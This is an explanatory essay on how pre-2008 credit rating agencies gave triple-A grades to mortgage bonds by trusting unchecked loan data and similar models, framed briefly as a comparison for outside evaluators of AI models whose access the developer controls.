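# Credit Rating Agencies Before 2008 as a Comparison for Outside Evaluators of AI Models

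## How did pools of risky mortgages get triple-A ratings?

A credit rating agency publishes letter grades that give its opinion of how likely a borrower or bond is to pay what it owes. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave their highest grade, triple-A, to hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds backed by American home loans, and many of those bonds later lost value. The agencies relied on loan data from the sellers without verifying it, and they used similar models, so two agencies could give a bond the same wrong grade for the same reason.

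Companies that build AI models now ask outside evaluators to test a model before its release, but the company decides which version the evaluators see, for how long and with what tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 was between two and three weeks. Several evaluators who reach the same verdict on such terms may be in the same position as the rating agencies. How similar their positions are depends on how the ratings came about.

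### Pools, tranches and cushions

A lender that makes a home loan can keep it and collect the payments for thirty years, or sell it. In a securitization, an arranger, usually an investment bank, buys several thousand loans and places them in a trust, a legal shell that owns the loans and does no other business. The trust sells investors bonds called residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), and the homeowners' monthly payments go to the bondholders. By 2006 most subprime loans, which are loans to people with poor credit histories, were securitized. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) reports $600 billion of new subprime loans and $449 billion of new subprime securities that year, a ratio of 75%, up from 46% in 2001.

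If all bondholders shared losses equally, each bond would be about as risky as the average loan in the pool. Arrangers instead divided the bonds into tranches, classes that take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a trust owns $100 million of loans and funds them with four tranches: $80 million senior, $15 million mezzanine, $3 million junior and $2 million equity. The equity holders take the first $2 million of losses, the junior holders take the next $3 million, and so on up to the senior holders. The share of the pool beneath a tranche is its credit enhancement, or cushion.

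| Tranche | Size | Cushion | Pool loses 2% | Pool loses 10% | Pool loses 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | $80m | 20% | nothing | nothing | $5m (6.25% of the tranche) |
| Mezzanine | $15m | 5% | nothing | $5m (a third) | $15m (all) |
| Junior | $3m | 2% | nothing | $3m (all) | $3m (all) |
| Equity | $2m | none | $2m (all) | $2m (all) | $2m (all) |

For a pool to lose 25% of its value, more than 25% of its loans have to default, because lenders recover part of their money by selling the foreclosed houses. If they recover half of what each defaulting borrower owed, half of the loans have to default to cause a 25% loss.

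Real deals had more classes but a similar structure. Ashcraft and Schuermann, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe one from 2006, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, which held about $881 million of loans from the subprime lender New Century. Its five senior classes made up 79.35% of the total, nine mezzanine classes 17.55% and two lower classes 1.70%. The remaining 1.40% was a surplus of loans over bonds, which served as the equity tranche. S&P and Moody's gave matching grades to all sixteen classes of bonds above it. The trust also had a source of protection that the table leaves out. Borrowers paid 8.30% interest on average, while the trust's bonds, fees and hedging cost about 6.19%. The difference of 2.11% a year, called the excess spread, could absorb losses before any tranche did.

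Whether a 20% cushion is thick enough depends on how likely borrowers are to default together. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 equal loans, each with a 14% chance of default, and the lender recovers half of what a defaulting borrower owes. If the defaults are independent, about 140 loans will default (the standard deviation is about 11). The senior holders lose money only if more than 400 do, which practically never happens. Now suppose house prices have a one-in-ten chance of falling across the country, and that half of the loans default if they fall and a tenth default if they don't. Each borrower still has a 14% chance of default (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10%), but there is now a one-in-ten chance that the pool loses 25% and the senior holders lose $5 million. Ashcraft and Schuermann make the general point that a large pool averages out the risks specific to single borrowers and leaves only the risks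 they all share. A triple-A grade on such a bond is therefore mostly a judgement about shared risk.

Arrangers also applied the method a second time. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a bond that draws its payments from a pool of other bonds, which before 2008 were largely the lower tranches of RMBS. Suppose a CDO buys the $3 million junior tranche from each of thirty-three trusts like the one in the table and divides the resulting $99 million into new tranches. Each junior tranche takes the losses between 2% and 5% of its pool. If a few pools do badly while the rest do well, the CDO's lower tranches absorb the losses and protect its senior holders. If all thirty-three pools lose 5% in one downturn, every bond the CDO owns is worthless and even its senior holders lose everything, although the senior holders of the original RMBS lose nothing. The second round of pooling therefore depended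 much more than the first on the assumption that defaults were separate.

### From the arranger's proposal to the committee's vote

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, examined all three agencies over ten months. Its *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) describes the usual rating process. The arranger first sent the agency data on each loan, the tranches it proposed to sell, and the cushion it proposed for each tranche. The agency accepted the loan data without checking it.

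A lead analyst then estimated, with the agency's model and some judgement, how many of the loans would default under economic conditions of varying severity and how much the trust would recover from each foreclosure. The most severe scenario fixed the cushion for triple-A. In the SEC staff's illustration, 40% of the loans default in that scenario and the trust recovers half of what those borrowers owe, so the pool loses 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%, and a triple-A tranche needs at least 20% of the deal beneath it. Milder scenarios fixed thinner cushions for AA, A and the grades below. Ashcraft and Schuermann state the rule more formally. The model yields a probability distribution for the pool's total loss, L. Each grade carries a probability of default, PD, and the cushion CE for that grade is the level of loss at which

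Pr(L > CE) = PD.

The triple-A cushion thus lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where historical data are thinnest.

Excess spread could count toward the required cushion, along with junior bonds. The agency simulated the trust's monthly cash flows to determine how much credit to give excess spread. In a Moody's example that Ashcraft and Schuermann reproduce, the top grade requires a cushion of 22.50%. Excess spread covers 9.25 points of this in the simulation, so only 13.25% of the bonds have to rank below the top tranche and the other 86.75% can be triple-A. Ashcraft and Schuermann warn that the results of such simulations can be quite sensitive to their assumptions.

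The analyst then compared these requirements with the cushions in the arranger's proposal. If a cushion was too small, the analyst told the arranger before any rating was final, and the arranger could accept a lower grade or enlarge the cushion. Arrangers generally wanted the largest senior tranche that would pass, because it was the cheapest to fund. In the GSAMP deal, the triple-A classes paid investors between 0.07 and 0.24 percentage points over Libor, the benchmark rate for loans between banks, while the lowest mezzanine class paid 2.05 points over it. An arranger seeking a better grade could move a few million dollars from one class to another in an afternoon, whereas a manufacturer has to pay down debt or run its business differently, which takes years.

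In this back-and-forth, arrangers built deals to meet the requirement with as little to spare as possible, so the cushion had no slack to absorb a mistake in the requirement itself. If the analyst estimated severe losses at 20% when 25% was the better figure, the arranger delivered a cushion of 20%.

Once the structure was settled, the lead analyst made a recommendation to a committee of analysts, which voted on the rating of each tranche. An arranger who disliked the result could usually appeal. The agency then published its ratings. It typically collected a fee only if it issued them, though some contracts gave it a smaller payment for work on a deal that fell through. SEC staff found that none of the three agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs, and that they did not always record why they had departed from their own models (SEC 2008).

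### What a triple-A grade claimed

S&P's ratings expressed how likely a bond was to default, whereas Moody's also took some account of how much investors would lose if it did. This made Moody's ratings closer to a measure of expected loss (the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money lost). Moody's benchmark for triple-A, which it writes as Aaa, was an expected loss of under 0.0016% over five years, or less than $16 on every $1 million.

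In the worked example, the $80 million senior tranche loses 6.25% of its value when the pool loses 25%. For the tranche to stay within Moody's benchmark, the chance of that loss has to be below 0.0016 ÷ 6.25, or about one in 3,900, even if the pool can never lose more than 25%. In the pool where falling house prices caused the same loss, the chance was one in ten. Whether the tranche deserved its rating would depend almost entirely on which of these probabilities was closer to the truth, and nobody could determine that by looking at the individual loans.

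Investors also could not easily check the claim against results. Ashcraft and Schuermann point out that over 1983–2006, about seven in 10,000 issuers with investment-grade ratings from Moody's (the top four letter grades) defaulted in a given year. If three or eleven defaulted instead, it would be very hard to tell whether the ratings were off or the year was unusual. Triple-A ratings are even harder to check because the default probabilities are far smaller. A wrong triple-A rating can look right for years, until there is a downturn of the kind it was supposed to allow for.

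S&P told investors in 2007 that its scale was uniform, and that a triple-A securitized bond should be as sound as a triple-A corporate one. Tillman (2007), testifying for S&P before the Senate Banking Committee that September, said that AAA "is not a guarantee or promise of performance" and that ratings address only credit risk. She added that only 1.09% of the RMBS that S&P had rated BBB, three letter grades below AAA, had defaulted since the late 1970s, though American house prices mostly rose over that period.

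### Why the grade was worth so much

Regulators had written ratings into their rules long before the mortgage boom. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, this began in 1936, when the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Insurance and pension regulators followed. In 1975 the SEC tied the capital that securities dealers must hold to the ratings of their bonds, and it recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the agencies whose ratings counted for this rule. Few other agencies gained that status, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only three again.

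The most valuable rule for mortgage bonds concerned bank capital, the bank's own money that it must set against possible losses. Banks had to hold capital equal to 4% of their mortgages, but only 1.6% of their privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better. A bank with $100 million of home loans needed $4 million of capital. If it sold the loans to a trust and bought back the $80 million senior tranche, it needed only $1.28 million, though it still bore the losses of a severe downturn.

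The Mercatus Center, which favours market solutions, mainly blames such rules. Ashcraft and Schuermann stress the investors' own mandates, which often limited risk by letter grade without distinguishing between corporate and structured bonds. A fund manager could buy the mortgage bond, collect a higher yield than on a corporate bond of the same grade, and stay within the mandate. They note that the higher yield should have suggested higher risk. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since in both the buyer needed the rating and had little reason to investigate further.

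Investment banks underwrote nearly $2 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2006, according to an S&P figure that Senator Carl Levin cited in an April 2010 opening statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and all of those securities needed ratings. Ashcraft and Schuermann note that the senior classes of a subprime deal, which generally had the highest rating, always supplied by far the largest part of the funding.

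### Who paid for the rating

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, mostly on railroad bonds. For about sixty years, the rating agencies made money by selling manuals to investors, a model economists call subscriber-pays. Moody's and Fitch switched in 1970, and S&P a few years later, to issuer-pays, in which the seller of a security pays for its rating. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a manual that only one of them had bought.

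The arranger of a mortgage deal paid for its ratings, and had also designed the bonds and supplied the loan data. Ashcraft and Schuermann cite S&P fees of up to 0.12% of face value for structured products, against at most 0.0425% for corporate bonds. At the top rate, a deal the size of GSAMP 2006-NC2 would have brought in about $1 million. Levin said in his statement that the three agencies' combined revenue had risen from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex products.

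An agency paid by the issuer has a motive to rate too generously, since a disappointed client can take the next deal to a competitor. Concern for its reputation gives the agency some reason to resist with corporate bonds, where thousands of issuers each bring a little business and defaults show up one by one. It had less reason to resist with mortgage bonds, because a small number of investment banks brought deal after deal and the losses that might have embarrassed it would not appear until house prices fell.

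## What loan data did the agencies receive, and who checked it?

Analysts rated mortgage deals from the loan tape, a data file from the arranger with a row for each loan and a column for each fact about it. They did not meet the borrowers or see their houses. Fitch described the columns that mattered most to its model in a November 2007 report, which NCRC (2008), a coalition of American community groups, later attached to a letter to the SEC. The main drivers of default were the credit score and two ratios of debt to house value, followed by the purpose of the loan and whether the owner lived in the house.

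The credit score, usually a FICO score, summarizes a person's repayment history in one number. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the loan divided by the value of the house, and the combined ratio (CLTV) adds any other loan secured on the same house. Someone who buys a $300,000 house with a first mortgage of $240,000 and a second mortgage of $60,000 has an LTV of 80% and a CLTV of 100%. That buyer has put in no money and loses little by defaulting if the price falls. Occupancy also matters, because people default more readily on an investment property than on the house they live in. The tape also recorded the borrower's debt-to-income ratio and how the lender had documented the income. On a "stated income" loan, the lender accepted the income the borrower reported without verifying it.

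| Field | Source of the entry | How it could be wrong | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | Credit bureau | Borrower "borrows" a stranger's good account | The full credit report |
| LTV | Appraiser | Valuation too high | A second appraisal or a computer estimate |
| CLTV | Lender's record of other loans | Second mortgage missing | The local registry of deeds |
| Occupancy | Borrower's statement | Investor claims to be a resident | The borrower's address in other records |
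| Income, debt-to-income | Borrower or broker | Inflated income, missing debts | Bank statements, typical pay for the job |

### From the borrower to the agency

A mortgage broker often stood between borrower and lender. According to Fitch's report, the broker was usually the only person who dealt with the borrower directly, and also gathered most of the paperwork and sometimes chose the appraiser. A broker who wanted a loan to go through could change an income figure with or without the borrower's knowledge. Borrowers could also raise their own credit scores by paying internet companies to have them added as an "authorized user" of a reliable stranger's credit account. Fitch cites estimates that one such account raised a FICO score by 50 to 75 points and that several could raise a poor score by as much as 200.

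Appraisers worked under a different pressure, because a valuation below the agreed price could stop a sale. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market*, found that 45% of appraisals on purchase loans exactly equalled the purchase price and that almost none fell below it. Across the securitized loans they studied, appraisals averaged 5% higher than estimates from computer programs called automated valuation models. If the automated estimate is right and the appraisal is 5% higher, a loan with a reported LTV of 80% has a true LTV of 84%.

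The lender's underwriters, who decided whether an application met the lender's rules, were the first people who could compare these claims with one another, because they had the credit report, bank statements and sale contract in one folder. Fitch blamed the volume of applications for much of what they missed. Lenders had moved to automated approval and less experienced checkers, and they often gave broker-supplied information only a cursory look.

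The seller of the loans usually gave the arranger representations and warranties, which are promises about the loans, and had to buy back any loan that broke one. But Fitch pointed out that if a lender's rules let it accept a borrower's stated income without checking it, a loan based on a false income might not break the promise that the lender had followed its rules. Someone also had to look for breaches, and by then the lender might be bankrupt.

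Arrangers could also catch errors through due diligence, which meant checking loan files against the lender's rules and the reported data. They paid outside firms to do this, but *Ten Years of Evidence* (Griffin, 2020), a review of research on mortgage fraud, reports that they then put loans that those firms had found deficient into the pools. Griffin discloses a stake in the matter, since he owns a company that consults on mortgage fraud and another that is suing banks over these securities. On this point, though, he relies on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, and on facts that banks admitted in settlements with the Department of Justice.

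Due diligence therefore found bad loans but did not keep them out of the bonds. Griffin notes that pension funds, insurers and other ordinary buyers of triple-A bonds, who depended on the ratings, did not get the arrangers' private due diligence results.

### Why the agencies did not check

The rating agencies were the last to review a deal before it reached investors. SEC staff found that no rule required them to verify the loan data or to insist that the arranger perform due diligence. In their codes of conduct, all three agencies disclosed that they relied on the information arrangers supplied. They also did not ask arrangers to state that anyone had carried out due diligence, though asking would have taken almost no effort.

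The agencies argued in their defence that checking was the job of other parties to the deal. In their view, an agency gave an opinion on credit risk, and the arranger was responsible for the facts. The closing notice of Fitch's 2007 report likewise states that the company "does not audit or verify the truth or accuracy" of the information it uses.

The agencies' defence has some merit. They did not hide their practice, and a rating company would need a very different staff to inspect thousands of loan files per deal. An analyst who rates a corporate bond also relies on figures from the company, but an outside auditor has normally signed those accounts, and nobody had signed the loan tape in the same way. The arranger was responsible for the facts, and it earned its profit by selling the bonds. Its findings about the loans were private, and a buyer who wanted reassurance looked at the rating,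 which the agency had based on the arranger's figures without checking them.

Fitch also had a practical objection to checking the loan tapes. It distinguished data that were wrong, such as a miscalculated debt-to-income ratio, from data that were technically correct but misleading, such as an implausible stated income that the lender had recorded accurately. Fitch thought the misleading data did more damage, and that more re-verification of tapes would therefore raise costs and miss the larger problem. It preferred that agencies assess how carefully each lender approved its loans.

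An auditor can check the tape against the loan file, and can check the file against the borrower's actual circumstances. If a waiter claims to earn $9,000 a month and the lender types in $9,000, the first check finds nothing wrong, even if the claim is false. Fitch was right that a tape audit would pass this loan, but it gave no figures to support its view that such cases outweighed plain errors. Its argument also doesn't excuse skipping the second check. In the same report, Fitch proposed reviewing lenders' files directly and said this could make ratings more accurate. In February 2008 S&P promised to collect more information on how lenders and arrangers checked their data. In a letter to the SEC, the NCRC argued that the agencies had, or should have had, access to the files all along.

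### What Fitch found in 45 files

In 2007, Fitch reviewed some loan files because the newest subprime loans were failing faster than falling home prices and risky loan terms could explain. It picked 45 loans from deals it had rated, all from 2006. Its analysts wanted loans that looked good in the data but went bad anyway, so they chose mostly purchase loans with FICO scores between 650 and 770 that also had a high CLTV, stated income and, in many cases, early missed payments, all of which carry more risk. The average FICO score was 686 and the average CLTV was 93%.

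The analysts then read the complete files from the lender and the servicer, the company that collects the payments. They had not asked for these files when they rated the deals. They reported apparent fraud or misrepresentation in almost every file. In 66% of them, about 30 loans, the borrower had claimed to live in the house but never had. In 51%, the property's value or condition differed materially from the original appraisal, or the appraisal contradicted itself or contained items outside normal limits. Income or employment looked doubtful in 44%, and 22% contained a credit bureau fraud alert that the lender had on file. Some lenders had confirmed a borrower's job by asking the borrower or the borrower's spouse.

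These percentages cannot be read as rates for subprime loans in general, because Fitch chose loans that had failed. It had no comparison group of similar loans that borrowers were paying on time, so even the link between the faults and the defaults is a matter of judgement. Fitch acknowledged that 45 loans could not support a broad claim about its portfolio, but called the findings indicative of what was driving the high delinquencies. It also cited a BasePoint Analytics study of over three million loans, which found false statements in as many as 70% of those that defaulted within months. BasePoint sold fraud analysis, and its figure also describes only failed loans.

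Fitch's review is better evidence of what someone reading the loan files could have noticed. Fitch concluded that in most cases adequate underwriting, quality control and fraud-prevention tools could have identified the fraud before the lender released the money. Fraud alerts and implausible incomes were visible from the start. False claims about occupancy were harder to detect, because some of the evidence emerged only when the servicer sent someone to the house or could not find the borrower there. An agency that read the files before rating a deal would have caught many of the faults Fitch listed, but probably not all the false occupancy claims, which were the most common.

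### How often the reported data were false

Economists estimated how common false entries were by comparing the data investors received on large numbers of loans, good and bad, with records the arrangers did not control. The agencies' tapes and the investor data drew on the same loan records, so their errors were probably much the same.

Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, looked for one kind of misreporting, in which the data listed no other mortgage on the house although the borrower had taken out a second one at the same time. They matched the disclosed data with the borrowers' files at Equifax, a credit bureau. Of the loans with no reported second mortgage, just over 7% had one, or 13.6% on a broader definition. Among loans for buying a house rather than refinancing one, the figure was more than 14%. The data understated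 the CLTV of the misreported loans by about 20 percentage points on average, the same gap as in the example of the $300,000 house.

In *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (Atlanta Fed, 2013), Paul Willen of the Boston Fed and two colleagues commented on an earlier draft and disputed how much any of this mattered. In a second article, *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (Atlanta Fed, 2013), they also questioned the credit bureau records used to check the loan data. Credit bureaus make mistakes, and second mortgages that appeared in the investors' data were missing from the bureau's files about as often as the reverse. If the bureau was that unreliable, some of the entries counted as false might have been true.

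The published version of the study largely answers this. Piskorski and his co-authors searched the registries of deeds, where lenders record their legal claims on a house, and found almost all of the second mortgages missing from the data. They also obtained the internal database of a large subprime lender, which contained almost every second mortgage missing from the data on that lender's loans. The lender therefore knew about these mortgages, but the information was lost somewhere between its records and the investors' data. Here the tape disagreed with the lender's file, which is the type of error that Fitch considered the smaller problem.

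Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, used a broader measure of misreporting and found a far higher rate. Around 48% of loans showed at least one of three signs of misreporting: an unreported second mortgage, a false claim of occupancy, or an overstated appraisal. They checked the loan data against public property records and an automated valuation model. In the 2013 draft that Willen and his colleagues discussed, an appraisal counted as overstated if the model's valuation was more than 10% below it.

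That definition accounts for part of the gap between 7% and 48%, and it is the weakest of the three. Willen and his colleagues compared appraisers and computer models to people guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar, who will often disagree without anyone lying. If appraisers and models differed only in this way, a high appraisal would do little to predict whether the borrower later paid. Kruger and Maturana found that high appraisals did predict delinquency, which suggests that many of them were too high, though not that any particular one was dishonest. The 2013 draft also widened the gap by leaving out refinancing loans, which had much lower rates of misreporting. The Atlanta Fed article attributes almost all of the difference on second mortgages and occupancy to that decision.

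| Study | What counts as misreporting | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piskorski and colleagues | Second mortgage missing from the data | Credit bureau files, deeds | 7% of loans with none reported; over 14% for purchase loans |
| Griffin and Maturana | Missing second mortgage, false occupancy or overstated appraisal | Property records, automated valuations | About 48% with at least one |

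The two studies agree on more than the table shows. Both found that misreported loans failed more often, with defaults about 70% higher in one study and delinquencies 51% higher in the other. Both found the problem in fully documented loans as well as in those with little paperwork, so an agency could not have avoided it by marking down low-documentation loans. In both, most of the unreported second mortgages came from the same lender as the first: two-thirds in Griffin and Maturana, and virtually all in Piskorski et al. One study relied mainly on credit bureau data and the other on property records, so a flaw in either source is unlikely to explain the agreement.

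But property records have errors too, and two suppliers can have the same ones. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compared the house-sale records of two American data brokers, Cotality and ATTOM. Of the 6,251 sales that were missing from Cotality's data and missing or faulty in ATTOM's, 5,432 were missing from both. This is partly because a 2018 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer regulator, required the two companies to share data. Comparing the two brokers will therefore often fail to reveal a missing sale. In the mortgage studies, such gaps would hide second mortgages and make the estimates too low.

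*Misreporting of Second Liens in Portfolio Mortgages and Privately Securitized Mortgages*, a preliminary draft by Yavas and Zhu, examines loans that banks kept as well as loans they sold. More than 27% of the kept loans and 33% of the sold ones had second mortgages, and over 40% of those second mortgages did not appear in the data as they should have. A bank has no reason to deceive itself about a loan it intends to keep, so some of the errors presumably came from poor record-keeping rather than an attempt to fool investors. The cause made little difference to a rating agency, because a careless omission lowered the reported combined loan-to-value ratio (CLTV) as much as a deliberate one.

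### How one false entry reached every rating

Piskorski and his co-authors found that loans with a hidden second mortgage were about 10 percentage points (70%) more likely to default than similar loans without one. This implies that roughly 14% of the similar loans defaulted.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 equal purchase loans, all reported at a combined loan-to-value ratio (CLTV) of 80%, but 140 of them have a hidden second mortgage. An agency that trusts the reported data expects 14% of the loans to default, or 140. If the loans with a hidden second mortgage default at a rate of 24%, the better estimate is 860 × 14% + 140 × 24%, or 154 defaults. If the trust recovers half of what each defaulting borrower owes, the expected loss is 7.7% of the pool instead of 7.0%. In a similar calculation for the Atlanta Fed, Willen and his colleagues concluded that a buyer who trusted the data completely would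 see about 9% more defaults than forecast, a small part of what later went wrong.

The same error makes the triple-A cushion too thin. In the SEC staff's illustration, a 40% default rate in the severe scenario required a 20% cushion. If hidden second mortgages also raise those loans' default rate by 70% in a severe downturn, the overall rate is 40% × (0.86 + 0.14 × 1.7), or 43.9%, and the cushion should be about 22%. If they raise it by only 10 percentage points, the study's average, the cushion should be 20.7%. On a $100 million deal, between $0.7 million and $2 million of the bonds sold as triple-A should have ranked lower.

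A second, hypothetical agency has a stricter model, in which 45% of the loans default in the severe scenario. The 70% increase applies to both agencies.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Cushion required on the reported data | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Cushion required on the true data | 22.0% | 24.7% |
| Shortfall | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

Both agencies require too little cushion, and B's shortfall is slightly larger than A's, although an arranger who saw the 2.5-point difference between them might conclude that B was the cautious one. Both cushions would be too low with other numbers too. Write f(x) for the cushion that an agency's model requires when the CLTV is x. In any sensible model f rises with x, because borrowers with less of their own money at stake default more often. If the tape gives a value x′ that is lower than the true x, then f(x′) < f(x) for every agency, whatever else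 is in its model. Averaging the agencies' answers does not help, because the average of numbers that are all too low is also too low.

The best objection to this reasoning is that analysts estimate models like f from past loans, some of which also had hidden second mortgages. A model fitted to those loans reflects how often loans that lenders reported at 80% defaulted, including the misreported ones. Its forecast therefore already accounts for the ordinary amount of misreporting, and only an increase would make it inaccurate. Willen and his colleagues made this argument about investors, and it applies equally to agencies. They added that the increase was small. In Griffin and Maturana's data, false occupancy claims rose from about 11% of loans in 2002 to about 13% in 2006, and hidden second mortgages were mostly less common in the worst years of subprime lending than in 2003 and 2004.

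The objection holds for the average pool, but an agency rates particular pools, and misreporting varied between them. Griffin and Maturana found that it explained a substantial part of the differences in later losses between pools. Griffin adds that the lenders with the most misreporting gained market share until 2006. Suppose both agencies' models already account for a typical 14% rate of hidden second mortgages, and agency A still requires a 20% cushion. By the same arithmetic, a pool with no hidden second mortgages needs only 18.2%, while one in which 30% of the loans have them needs 22%. The two pools' loan tapes can look identical, so A will require 20% for each. Both agencies will be too strict on the clean pool and too lenient on the other.

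## How similar were the agencies' models?

Each agency wrote its own model. Moody's calculated a bond's expected loss, while S&P and Fitch calculated its probability of default, but all three used much the same loan data. Their historical data also came from decades when house prices had fallen badly in Texas or California but not, since the Great Depression, nationwide. To rate CDOs, the agencies used only the ratings of the mortgage bonds inside them, many of them ratings they had issued themselves, and did not examine the underlying loans.

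### How Moody's turned loans into an expected loss

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) reconstructs the method Moody's used to rate subprime pools from about 1996 to the end of 2006. The Commission's staff worked from the company's own publications, not the software, and they warn that they left out many details.

The analyst began with the average loss. For each loan, Moody's estimated a probability of default and a severity, which is the share of the loan that the trust loses if the borrower defaults. Their product was the loan's expected loss. A higher loan-to-value ratio (LTV) raised both numbers. A higher credit score lowered only the probability of default, and mortgage insurance lowered only the severity. Adjustable rates and interest-only payments raised the probability of default, and having the owner live in the house lowered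 it. LTV had a large effect. In one hypothetical pool, raising the average LTV by ten points increases the expected loss from 0.82% to 1.39%, and in a riskier pool from 2.96% to 4.76%.

Moody's then multiplied the result by an originator factor, which was below one for lenders it trusted and above one for lenders it did not. This was one of the few places where knowledge of a lender's habits could correct for loan data that made mortgages look safer than they were.

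The average loss does not show how bad a bad outcome might be, so Moody's also chose a standard deviation, using a lower one for pools with more loans and for pools with loans from many parts of the country. It then drew a lognormal curve with that average and standard deviation. A lognormal curve excludes losses below zero and has a long right tail, which leaves some probability for very large losses.

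Finally, the analyst worked out the expected loss of each tranche. If L is the pool's total loss and CS is the cushion under the tranche, then

expected loss = sum of (L − CS) × Pr(L), over every L greater than CS.

If a pool loses $3 million and the cushion is $1 million, that outcome adds $2 million times its probability to the bond's expected loss. Moody's expressed the total expected loss as a reduction in the bond's yield and looked up the matching grade in a table.

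Suppose Moody's expects a pool to lose 5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the arranger proposes a senior tranche with a 22% cushion. Leaving aside excess spread and the conversion to yield, the tranche's expected loss under the lognormal curve is about 0.0015% of its value, just inside Moody's triple-A limit of 0.0016%. Now suppose Moody's misjudged the lender and should have used an originator factor of 1.2 instead of 1.0. The pool's true average loss is then 6%, a fifth higher than Moody's estimate, and the standard deviation is 3 points. The tranche's expected loss is about 0.006%, roughly four times the estimate and well over the triple-A limit.

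The shape of the curve could also mislead. The pool in the earlier example loses 25% if house prices fall nationally, which has a one-in-ten chance, and 5% otherwise. Its average loss is 7% and its standard deviation is 6 points. A lognormal curve with that average and standard deviation gives a less than 4% chance of a loss above 20%, but the real chance is 10%. Even an analyst who had both numbers right would therefore have underestimated the risk from a national fall. The lower standard deviation for geographically spread pools made the curve narrower still.

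### The scenario models

In 2003 Moody's introduced a simulation model, Moody's Mortgage Metrics or M3, first for jumbo loans, which are large loans to borrowers with good credit, and for Alt-A loans, which fall between prime and subprime. Moody's built it using data on more than 500,000 mortgages from a vendor, Loan Performance. M3 ran each loan in a pool through 1,250 economic scenarios, each with its own path of interest rates, state unemployment and state house prices. The resulting 1,250 loss figures replaced the lognormal curve.

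House prices rose by about 4% a year on average across the scenarios. After three years at that rate, a house is worth 12.5% more, and a loan that started at 80% of its value is then 71% of its value, even if the borrower has repaid no principal. A borrower in trouble can then sell or refinance instead of defaulting. Some scenarios included falling prices, but as departures from a rising trend.

Moody's phased in a version for subprime loans, M3 Subprime, only in late 2006, so it used its older method for most of the boom. Roger Stein, who led the team that built the new version, later explained it to investigators, and the main passages are in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*. Moody's mortgage analysts thought that the losses the model produced from historical data were too low, even for an average year, so the modellers changed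 its parameters until the output matched the analysts' views. For example, they lowered the assumed rate at which borrowers paid off their loans early, because a repaid loan can no longer default.

To set the triple-A cushion, Moody's multiplied the loss in the worst of the 1,250 scenarios by more than two. If a pool lost 10% in that scenario, the starting point for its cushion was above 20%. Moody's needed some step of this kind because the worst of 1,250 scenarios is roughly a one-in-1,250 event, and the senior tranche in the first section's worked example needed odds of about one in 3,900. Moody's chose the factor based on the losses its analysts considered severe enough for a set of representative pools. Stein said historical data "provided no guidance in this regard".

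This is partly to Moody's credit, because the analysts' judgement raised the loss estimates above what the historical data implied. But it also means that opinion determined the size of the cushion under the largest and safest-looking tranche. Stein defended the model as a way to explain ratings to outsiders and to rank pools consistently. Ranking helps someone choosing between two pools, but it does not help the buyer of a triple-A bond if the cushions under all the pools are too thin.

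Mark Zandi, chief economist of Moody's Economy.com, a subsidiary separate from the unit that rated bonds, was gloomier. In October 2006 he forecast that house prices would crash in nearly 20 metropolitan areas. He also said there was a high chance that they would fall nationally in 2007, for the first time since the Great Depression.

### S&P's formula and its old loans

Frank Raiter ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings from 1995 to 2005. According to *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), S&P's model until 1996 was a scorecard that added points for each feature of a loan. The 1996 version of S&P's software, LEVELS, instead calculated each loan's probability of default with a formula that S&P had estimated from about 250,000 past loans, with the borrower's credit score as a major variable. A committee then checked that the analyst had followed the steps but, unlike the committees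 at Moody's, did not vote on the result.

S&P had no loan performance records of its own, and the customers who paid for its ratings supplied the loan data for its 1996 model. S&P later bought data from vendors. For a time, then, the industry S&P was judging supplied both the loans to be rated and the historical data S&P used to rate them.

LEVELS also contained a house price index for metropolitan areas. Raiter says S&P had included the index to capture price declines but used it to adjust for increases as well. Presumably this made a pool from a city where prices had jumped look safer.

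The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2011), in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, concluded that the models at both S&P and Moody's were out of date. They lacked performance data for the riskiest new types of mortgage, and for periods of flat or falling house prices. In S&P's case the Subcommittee relied heavily on Raiter, whose account gives the sequence:

| Date | S&P's loan data and model |
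|---|---|
| 1996 | Formula from about 250,000 loans |
| Late 2002 or early 2003 | New version from about 650,000 loans |
| Early 2004 | Tests on about 2.8 million loans suggest the current model understates the risk of some Alt-A and subprime loans |
| March 2005 | S&P adjusts the existing model |
| 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets | Management refuses money for a model built on the 2.8 million loans |

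Raiter knew of no version of the larger model that went into use, but he retired in 2005 and could not have seen everything that happened afterward. He told the Subcommittee that S&P already had about 92% of the market for rating mortgage securities, so a better model would not have increased its revenue.

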